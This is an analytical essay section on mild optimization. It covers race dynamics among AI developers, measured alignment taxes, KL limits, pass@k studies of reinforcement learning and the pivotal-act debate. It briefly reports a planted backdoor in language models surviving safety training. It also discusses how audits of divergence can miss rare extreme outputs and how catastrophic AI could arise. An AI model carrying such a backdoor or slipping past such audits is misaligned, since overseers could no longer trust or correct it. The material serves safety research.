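In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competing developers would give up if only one of them could win. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

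The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

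s = μ / (e·n),

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up could overtake the leader only by taking so much risk that it would do no better than if it let the leader win.

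The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, which means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams cut safety and the best of five is rarely weak. Knowing more about capabilities also tends to raise the risk. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities, though when μ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

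The model fits mild optimization in several ways. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others, much as the two grid companies do. Developers can also see roughly where their rivals stand from public benchmarks, which puts them closer to the riskiest row of the table. And μ can be read as measuring how little a looser limit helps. For everyday answers, extra divergence soon adds little, which corresponds to a large μ and a fairly safe race. For rare discoveries, loosening the limit can matter more than skill, so the model predicts that developers competing for those would give up the most safety.

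The model fits real developers poorly in other respects. Companies selling AI products share a market and can recover from a bad year, so they have less reason to gamble than teams competing for a single prize. But the teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, and they lose everything they could have won if there is a disaster. A developer who lowers q doesn't know what the risk was before or what it is now, and outsiders may bear much of the harm. These last two differences could make real developers more reckless than the model predicts. Readers discussing the paper in *AI arms race* also objected that a system has to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world, and that the model has no government regulator.

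### Measured taxes

Most published measurements cover safety training in general, and their definition of the tax doesn't suit a limit on divergence. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for reasoning models, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. By this definition, a mild optimizer that improves on its base would have a tax of zero, even if an unrestricted rival improved far more. To measure how much a limit reduces performance, developers need to compare a model trained with the limit to the same model trained without it. Lambert's team made this comparison and found that a small KL penalty lowered its terminal agent's reward.

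The best-known early measurement of the alignment tax comes from InstructGPT. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* recounts that OpenAI saw scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation while training the first version. Mixing pretraining data into the training recovered most of the loss. People also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so for most users the tax was strongly negative.

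Safety training seems to be less of a burden for larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the benchmark scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Canale also found that, for a family of small text classifiers, the safety-training compute needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed only about four times as much. These results apply to fixing known problems. In a separate pilot on language models, a planted backdoor disappeared quickly when the researcher knew its trigger, but at four of five model sizes it survived safety training that didn't target the trigger.

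Newer reasoning models can lose much of their reasoning accuracy if the safety training is crude. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on examples of short, direct refusals. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the researchers instead had the model put the same examples into its own words and trained it on those versions, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and safety still reached 96.3%.

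Xie and colleagues attribute most of the damage to differences between the training examples and the model's own way of writing. Adding more of the outside examples moved the model further from its base and lowered its accuracy, while raising the share of reworded examples had the opposite effect. Staying near the base therefore reduced the loss of accuracy in this case. With another set of safety examples, however, rewording raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

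Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, accepted a measurable loss when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's skill at exploiting software flaws had grown unintentionally during training. Moonshot traced this to security-related material in two stages of training and removed that material from both, while keeping general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. To pass, the model had to make the target program run code of the model's choosing, within three attempts.

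According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released model solved 81% of these tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The version without the cuts beat V4.1-Flash, a competing open model from DeepSeek, by 4.8 points, and the released model trailed it by 4.7. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so the cuts seem to have left it competitive at the work most customers pay for.

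Moonshot changed what the model learned from, not how hard it optimized, so this isn't a case of mild optimization. It does show that a company in a close race will sometimes give up a measured advantage. But the sacrifice was modest, since the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Moonshot's stated principle also depends on what other models can do. It doesn't want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it justifies the release by noting that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The limit therefore loosens as competitors improve.

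### Commercial reasons for restraint

Developers have selfish reasons to avoid loosening the limit too far. Optimizing past the peak in true reward makes a product worse, and customers notice when an assistant becomes wordy or flattering. Moving away from the base also tends to destroy skills the model already had.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this loss in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Both methods could reach high scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning left older skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them, most sharply in mathematics.

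The difference in forgetting tracked how far each model had diverged from the base model, measured on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment that the researchers could run to completion, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models it explained 71%. The researchers also built a set of training labels that gave perfect accuracy with the least possible divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

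This gives developers a commercial motive to prefer small divergences, at least if the pattern holds in much larger models, which the researchers didn't test. But it is only a weak argument for a KL penalty, because reinforcement learning stayed close to the base model without one. Also, the best predictor of forgetting was the reversed divergence, KL(base || policy), which hardly changes when the model adopts new behavior. A developer who watches only for forgetting could therefore protect the model's ordinary skills and still miss a rare, catastrophic change.

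### Ways to keep the limit in place

One proposed variant of the quantilizer derives q from theory instead of leaving it to the developer's judgment. A more accurate proxy would justify a smaller q, so the agent could optimize harder with the same amount of overoptimization. The variant's proposer hopes this would make developers slightly less tempted to adjust q.

The same idea works with Taylor's bound. If the base causes a catastrophe once in a billion tries and the developer tolerates one in a million, q can't be less than 0.001. Anyone who wants a smaller q has to argue either that the base is safer than the developer assumed or that more risk is acceptable, and colleagues can challenge both claims. But nobody can measure the base's risk very well. Under commercial pressure, a developer could revise the estimate downward by a factor of ten and use the formula to justify lowering q by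 the same factor.

Outside pressure may be more reliable. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax through better methods and paying it, for example by persuading developers or helping them coordinate. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't take on a significant tax unless someone enforces common standards. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing technology and building trust, all of which lower the risk in most versions of their model. They also note that two of their remedies conflict, because teams that keep their capabilities secret may find it harder to reach agreements.

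No law or company safety framework appears to limit how far a model may diverge from its base. Company frameworks generally rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the European Union's AI Act uses training compute as one way to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. A rule about β would accomplish little, since the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, the reference model and how the software estimates divergence. A workable rule would have to name a fixed base and limit the finished system's total divergence from it, including any divergence added by selecting among the system's answers.

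An auditor with access to both models could check such a rule fairly easily by sampling outputs from the finished system, computing how many times more likely each one is than under the base model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If the system selects among several answers, the auditor would also have to estimate how the selection changes those probabilities. But the average can be low even if the system occasionally does something extreme. Enforcing a cap on the ratio would give stronger protection, but the auditor would need to find the outputs whose probability had risen most, and random samples are unlikely to include them.

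Competition matters less when a developer uses the agent only for its own research. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a tenfold or hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that work on alignment itself, depending on how much work is needed. If the work for each new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget without any tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%. A mildly optimizing agent could be worth using for this work even if it is slow and expensive, as long as its base has a reasonable chance of producing the ideas the research needs.

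## Discoveries that a human-like base rates as nearly impossible

Developers rarely know how likely their base is to produce a particular good idea, but an estimate exists for one famous move in the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game went against conventional teaching and helped it win. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the program had first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games, so the figure is close to a probability under a human base.

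### One surprising move or a game full of them

A quantilizer that started from human play could have found Move 37, which Google estimated a human would play 1 time in 10,000. If its score ranked the move above all others, the quantilizer would play it every time at q = 0.0001 and up to one time in ten at q = 0.001. Lee also found a move that Google put at 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win the fourth game. A player makes roughly 100 moves in a game, so if every position offered one such move, a professional would play one about once in a hundred games.

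Expertise can also make a player less likely to choose a good move than someone playing at random. About 325 points were empty when AlphaGo played Move 37, so a random player would have been about 30 times as likely to choose it as human players were estimated to be. Fan Hui says no experienced player would have chosen it.

Playing a whole game of such moves is much harder for a quantilizer. The base plays each one with probability 1 in 10,000, so it plays three with probability one in a trillion and a hundred with probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is far too unlikely for a quantilizer to reach at any q with a useful guarantee. As with the 40-step plan earlier, limiting each move separately, here at q = 0.0001, would make all hundred possible but would loosen the cap on the whole game to 10⁴⁰⁰.

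In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which had no human base. It learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then learned chess and shogi in the same way. DeepMind could drop the human base because the rules of Go define winning exactly, so the proxy reward was the true reward.

A human-like base could still be useful despite the 100–0 result, because many different sequences of moves can win a game. The p in the p/q bound is the total probability of every way to succeed. Losing 100 games in a row gives 95% confidence only that the older program's chance of winning was below about 3%. If that chance was one in a thousand, a quantilizer with that program as its base could win every time at q = 0.001, provided it could evaluate whole games in advance.

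### Plausible steps and improbable answers

Long proofs and programs also require many good choices in a row. The table assumes a proof of 300 steps, where the base has the same chance each time of writing a step from which it can still finish. It shows the base's chance of getting through all 300 steps and the divergence a policy would need to succeed every time. The last column gives the average number of draws if the system can reliably check each step and redraw the bad ones.

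| Chance of a good step | Chance of the whole proof | Divergence for certain success (nats) | Draws with a check on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.9% | 3.0 | 303 |
| 95% | 1 in 5 million | 15.4 | 316 |
| 90% | 1 in 53 trillion | 31.6 | 333 |
| 80% | 10⁻²⁹ | 66.9 | 375 |
| 50% | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 207.9 | 600 |

When each step has a 90% chance of success, every step looks easy, yet the whole proof is far less likely than the one-in-a-trillion plan from earlier. Because the per-step chances multiply, raising them from 95% to 99% makes the proof about 240,000 times more likely. A policy can make that change with 0.025 nats per step, or 7.4 nats in total.

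Reliable checks on single steps are hard to build. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, can reject an invalid step but doesn't show whether a valid one leads toward the theorem. Even so, very long proofs would be almost impossible to write without checking along the way. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the November 2026 proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A model that got each line right 99.9999% of the time would write the whole proof without an error only once in 36 million tries.

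However, the probability of one exact text can be very misleading. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small reasoning model could predict solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. On some competition problems, the small model gave each token of those solutions an average probability of about 81%. At that rate, a particular 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻⁹³. Yet the small model had solved these same problems within a few thousand tries, because a correct solution can be written in so many ways.

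In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a few hundred unlikely choices. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its success rate on a single try rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model, before this training, write new answers, but inserted the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This replaced about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 per answer, and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

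A token that isn't the base's first choice has a probability of at most one half. The base would therefore make the same 250 choices with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷⁵, and a policy that always makes them diverges from the base by at least 173 nats. But the base solved a tenth of the problems without help. If every problem had the average success rate, the improvement from replacing tokens would have required a divergence of only 0.03 nats.

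So most of the divergence wasn't needed to get more answers right. Part of it reflects style, since every mixed answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain, much as a good prompt might. The later replacements mattered more, and using the base's own top choices at those positions recovered only a small part of their benefit.

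### Whether training finds answers the base can't

Training could raise a model's success rate by teaching it to solve problems the base model could never solve, or by making it more reliable on problems the base model solves occasionally. Researchers usually try to distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If the base model can solve the same problems given enough tries, training has mainly improved reliability.

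*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The mathematics comparison used six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the AIME. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. One trained model was almost 30% ahead of its base on a single try, and the base still overtook it with more tries.

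The same pattern appeared in programming and in visual mathematics. Nearly all the AIME problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base could also solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did let the model solve problems its base could not. A KL penalty didn't preserve the range of problems the base could solve. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-try accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries.

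If this pattern held generally, it would favor mild optimization. A system that drew 128 answers from the base and kept one that passed a check would make no answer more than 128 times as likely as the base does, and its divergence from the base would be below 3.9 nats. On a programming test in *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), such a system would have solved 54% of the problems, while a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 26% on a single try. Training had raised the single-try rate from 21% to 26% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries from 54% to 52%.

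Such a system needs a reliable way to check answers. Training can eliminate much of the compute it needs for sampling. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, a single answer from their trained policy can get nearly as much reward as the best of K answers from the starting model.

Wu and colleagues tested the question with many more samples, drawing up to 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by ProRL, a long training run that periodically resets its reference model. Of 3,404 problems, both models solved 2,388, only the trained model solved 48, only the base solved 175, and neither solved the rest. Trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost more problems than they gained, though by smaller margins.

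The "invisible leash" of the title is this tendency for training to make a model more reliable without expanding the range of problems it can solve. On difficult graph-coloring puzzles, for example, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time on the first try and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 tries both solved every puzzle. But on three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of tries shown.

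The training data doesn't seem to be what limits reinforcement learning either. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a base model on the same problems, one by imitating example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, the reinforcement-learning model solved 41% of problems on a single try and the imitating model solved 36%. With 256 tries, the imitating model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the reinforcement-learning model 55%.

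*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side from Yue and colleagues. A curriculum, which orders problems from easier to harder, could teach a model tasks it almost never completes. If a task combines ten skills and the base model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 170,000 tries, too rarely for training on the full task to have successes to reward. Training on each skill separately is easy, and if it raises each success rate to 95%, the model completes the whole task about 60% of the time. The combination would have looked impossible in any of these pass@k tests, even though none of the individual skills is new.

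### Sharpening the base without a reward

If training only makes a base's good answers more frequent, it might be possible to get them without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample complete answers in proportion to the base's probability for each answer, raised to a power α, such as 4. This "sharpens" the base by making likely answers even more likely, and it needs neither a reward nor a verifier.

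Sharpening whole answers differs from the usual practice of favoring the most likely next token. For example, a base might open with A 40% of the time and then always give the same answer, and open with B the other 60% of the time and then choose equally among three answers. Raising the probabilities of the opening tokens to the fourth power makes the base choose B 84% of the time, but doing the same to the probabilities of complete answers makes it choose A 84% of the time, because A leads to the most likely single answer.

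An exact calculation would involve every possible answer. Karan and Du instead repeatedly rewrite random portions of an answer and tend to keep versions that are more probable under the base. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, their method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark and beat it on some tasks outside its training subject, including programming. It also preserved more variety. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues find that the sharpened distribution differs from the base mainly at a few uncertain decision points.

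The October 2026 tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that sharpening helps less on hard problems. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, it raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, but reinforcement learning was about 8 to 12 points ahead. On the AIME it gave no consistent improvement. The share of answers that ended without a result rose from 12% to 22%, so the 8,192-token limit may have been part of the problem.

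Sharpening is a poor way to find anything surprising, because it makes rare choices rarer. With α = 4, an answer that was 10⁻⁴ times as likely as another becomes 10⁻¹⁶ times as likely. A sharpened model of human play would almost never choose Move 37. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it uses a score, rather than the base's probabilities, to select which rare actions to make more common.

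### What pass@k can show

A base that fails a problem many times may still be able to solve it. If it fails 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. We can't tell from those failures whether it would succeed once in 10,000 tries or once in 10⁹⁰, yet a quantilizer could solve the problem in the first case and not in the second. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of samples, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer.

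Success can also mislead when a model gets many tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get 64% of them within 1,024 tries and 99.97% within 8,192. With 8,192 tries on the 2024 AIME, Wu and colleagues' base model got 93% and their trained model got 83%. Both did worse than random guessing would, so comparing their scores gives only weak evidence about their reasoning.

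Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some correct answers to check whether they were lucky guesses. For 24 of the 25 hardest school word problems that the base solved, at least one of its solutions was sound. The same was true for five of the six clear cases among hard AIME problems. Their programming results are more convincing because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

The growth of pass@k also shows how uneven the base's abilities are. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' base solved 30% of AIME problems in 16 tries. If it had a 10% chance on every problem, it would have solved 81%, so it must do fairly well on a few problems and very badly on most. On one kind of counting puzzle in Wu and colleagues' tests, going from one try to 1,024 took the base from 4% to 40%. Its chance per try on most of the remaining puzzles is therefore probably around 1 in 1,000 or lower. The same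 increase in tries took the trained model only from 28% to 30%.

Mixing the two models may avoid this loss of variety. With 256 tries, Zhang, Lu and colleagues' token-replacement method solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. At 16 tries, the trained model was ahead of its base by 40% to 30%, so the number of tries a base needs to catch up varies a good deal.

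All these tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems that people had already solved. They support the view that ordinary reasoning gains need only a modest ratio cap. They can't show how a much larger system would find a proof that no human has found.

### The mathematics of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics and related fields, as Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard to approximate, even poorly.

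Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, said that in its proof the AI invents a "completely new bizarre code" through a "crazy recursive construction", and she called the result "alien craziness". A code here is a mathematical way of representing information, and this one differs from the two standard codes she names. Her reaction resembles Fan Hui's to Move 37, but she was describing a long argument rather than a single choice.

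Other results contradicted what specialists believed. OpenAI's new algorithms compute the Fourier transform and multiply whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that Aaronson dates to the 1960s. The mathematician David Harvey noted that experts had widely believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication. The improvement is tiny, with a new running time of about n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Another result solved a problem about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected.

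Another surprise came in November, when OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least about n^(9/4) steps, matching a method it had already found. Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues were often extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. Aaronson had expected any proof that it exceeds 2 to be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

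Such beliefs affect which proofs a human-like base would attempt. A mathematician who is sure that ω is 2 has good reason to look for faster algorithms and little reason to spend years trying to prove that they don't exist. As with Move 37, expert judgment can make the base less likely to produce the right answer.

But some of the results were closer to human work. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of the quantum-computing results, and that few people had ever doubted another, L = BPL, though nobody could prove it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof. An accurate human base might therefore assign a reasonable probability to proving some of these theorems within a few years of work, and almost none to proving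 others.

### How likely the proofs were under a base model

Nobody seems to have published the probability of any of these proofs under a base model, and Aaronson's account doesn't include one. Human experts' surprise is a weak substitute because a pretrained model differs from a typical human. It has learned from far more mathematics than any one person could read, and it may be more likely to combine distant fields or try an approach that specialists consider ugly. But it also makes slips that a careful mathematician would not, and even small error rates compound over hundreds of steps. Its chance of producing a given proof could therefore be much higher or much lower than a human's.

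Some evidence suggests that today's finished systems don't depend on freak luck. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the two proofs establish different bounds, so OpenAI probably didn't just repeat Anthropic's argument. Both companies would be very unlikely to succeed if each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance, though rivalry may explain why they published within hours of each other. But both systems had been trained extensively and could use a great deal of computing, so their success is weak evidence about the models they started from.

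A developer with access to the base could roughly estimate its chance of reaching a proof by a particular route. The developer would divide the proof into lemmas, give the base everything before each lemma, and count how often it produces that lemma. If a proof has 20 lemmas and the base produces each one time in ten, its chance of following the whole route is 10⁻²⁰. With about a hundred samples per lemma, the estimate would typically be within a factor of about four. Calculating the probability of the finished text would not help, for the same reason that DeepSeek-R1's solutions looked so improbable.

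Such an estimate covers only one proof of the theorem. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that uses a more natural code. If so, the base's total chance of proving the conjecture could be much higher than its chance of finding OpenAI's proof. The base must also predate the publication of OpenAI's proof, since later models' training data may include it.

If the human-like base gave the proof a probability of around 10⁻²⁰, no quantilizer with a useful limit on whole proofs could find it. If the limit applied to each lemma instead, q = 0.1 and about 200 draws would be enough, provided the agent could recognize a useful lemma.

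## Whether transformative work needs stronger optimization

A company can do without any particular proof, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the world needs certain much larger feats, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform them. If he is right, mild optimization may do nothing to reduce the main danger from AI.

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which MIRI publishes on its website. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He calls the problem the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. People often suggest using AI only for some task that seems safe. He replies that the task either needs dangerous abilities after all or, more often, would do nothing to stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He gives the example of a sponge, which is safe but wouldn't stop the rival.

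### Three premises

The argument has three main premises:

1. A weak system doesn't prevent anyone from building a stronger one. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.
2. Stopping those groups takes a pivotal act, a single very large deed that keeps everyone else from building a catastrophic AI.
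3. No pivotal act is weak enough to be safe through weakness alone. It would have to be too hard for people to do today and yet easy enough for a harmless system, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why such a task should exist.

If all three hold, someone has to run a system that could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design keeps it stable. His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. He uses this example, which he doesn't recommend, to indicate roughly how much power the real act would take, because every candidate he knows of is politically unacceptable.

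The third premise applies directly to quantilizers, whose safety guarantee depends on a weakness, their inability to make very rare actions common. *Mild optimization* explains that a quantilizer behaves like a maximizer that believes an adversary can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as ordinary behavior stays reasonably safe on average. Ordinary behavior hardly ever leads to a very improbable outcome, so the adversary can ruin that outcome with little effect on the average. The quantilizer therefore avoids steering hard toward any such outcome, however good it looks. If a good long-run future is very improbable given the status quo, the quantilizer's plans will tend to fall short of it.

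Yudkowsky would accept an AI that performs a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Even with that much risk allowed, a quantilizer may be very unlikely to succeed. If the base succeeds with probability p and causes a catastrophe with probability c, the limits given earlier imply that a developer who accepts a probability r of catastrophe gets a chance of success of at most r × p/c. For the one-in-a-trillion plan from earlier, with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, accepting a 50% risk gives at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

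In these terms, the third premise is that ordinary behavior is far more likely to cause a catastrophe than to accomplish a pivotal act. The bound matters less if the same behavior rarely does both.

Training doesn't offer an easy way around this, because it needs successes to reinforce and nobody can attempt a pivotal act thousands of times. Yudkowsky gives the example of burning GPUs, which people would notice. He concludes that both the ability to perform such an act and the system's good behavior must carry over from cheaper, safer training tasks that differ greatly from it.

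### What counts as pivotal

Whether transformative work needs stronger optimization depends largely on how large an act has to be. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, calls *Pivotal act* a "guarded" term because people will be tempted to stretch it. Raemon's LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) quotes the original definition as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, according to Arbital, researchers were using the term for events that decisively settle a win or make one much more likely.

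The definition deliberately excludes small contributions to a large pool. An AI that could only prove theorems would not count, because mathematics is only one of many things that help alignment research. Arbital does count an AI that uploads human researchers by copying their minds into computers, because the uploads could do decades or centuries of alignment research without rushing.

The uploads in that example would have no thoughts that human researchers couldn't have, which implies that ordinary human research can be pivotal if there is enough of it soon enough. A faithful imitation of human researchers would work almost as well as the uploads, and a quantilizer's base is supposed to be such an imitation. The third premise therefore depends on whether developers can build that imitation without first building something dangerous.

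Raemon also objects to calling any delay of a few years or decades a pivotal act. One reply in the same discussion is that a delay does qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, if a second plan would succeed provided humanity survives for six years, a six-year delay is enough.

### Many contributions instead of one deed

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and agreed with him on a good deal. He doubts that anyone could build a reward function that an arbitrarily smart AI could safely optimize as hard as possible, which is the basic case for mild optimization. He also agrees that getting everyone not to build powerful AI is a difficult policy problem.

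Christiano rejects the second premise. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a misaligned AI would need for explosive growth. Together these effects could greatly reduce the risk, even if none is decisive. He also thinks that a laboratory powerful enough to force a limited policy on the world, such as restricting powerful computers, could dictate everything else as well, so governments would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence. He considers ordinary political influence a more promising way to get such a policy, even though success would be historically unusual.

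His answer to the training problem also suits a mildly optimizing agent. He expects early transformative systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects that at first involve many people. On this path, no system has to go straight from safe exercises to a pivotal act. An agent that takes small steps can stay close to human behavior at each one, though the ratio caps still multiply over the whole project.

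Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, accepts the third premise but objects to one institution acting alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters can disable any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part. Critch doesn't predict that the process will succeed, but he thinks it is safer because it changes the world piece by piece and doesn't frighten other laboratories into racing.

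Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounds less alarming than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions about the politics of the plan, but they don't show that any participant would need a dangerously powerful AI.

Other commenters addressed that question more directly. One argued that engineers can already build hardware that is practically impossible to hack, by fixing its code, duplicating its parts and severely limiting its inputs. Another replied that a system for detecting rogue AI would have to process many kinds of data and accept regular software updates, which would probably leave it open to a superhuman attacker. People may therefore be able to build the emitters with ordinary engineering but not yet know how to build the detector.

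In the discussion of Raemon's post, one critic of the term "pivotal act" compares AI safety to nuclear power plant safety. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but plants mostly stay safe because engineers add many layers of defense and keep failures from spreading. The critic also expects commercial pressure to help, since aligned systems may work better, but says this pressure may not be enough to ensure safety. A defender of the term replies that a rule of thumb about complex systems doesn't help people recognize exceptions, and that the low impact of earlier technologies does nothing to make AI low-impact.

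Raemon takes a position between them. He thinks it plausible that the world doesn't need a single decisive act, but warns that many vaguely helpful plans might not end the period of acute risk even if people carried them all out. The power plant comparison has a related weakness, because a plant's operators control the whole plant, while an AI developer doesn't control its rivals. Layers of defense answer the first premise only if they also protect people from systems that others built carelessly.

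### Rare outcomes from ordinary actions

Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team devoted to aligning superhuman AI, has argued for relying on large amounts of human-level work. On this view, developers need a system that is roughly as good at alignment research as people and trustworthy enough to do it. Many copies of that system can then work out how to align its successors, so developers don't need to align a superintelligence themselves.

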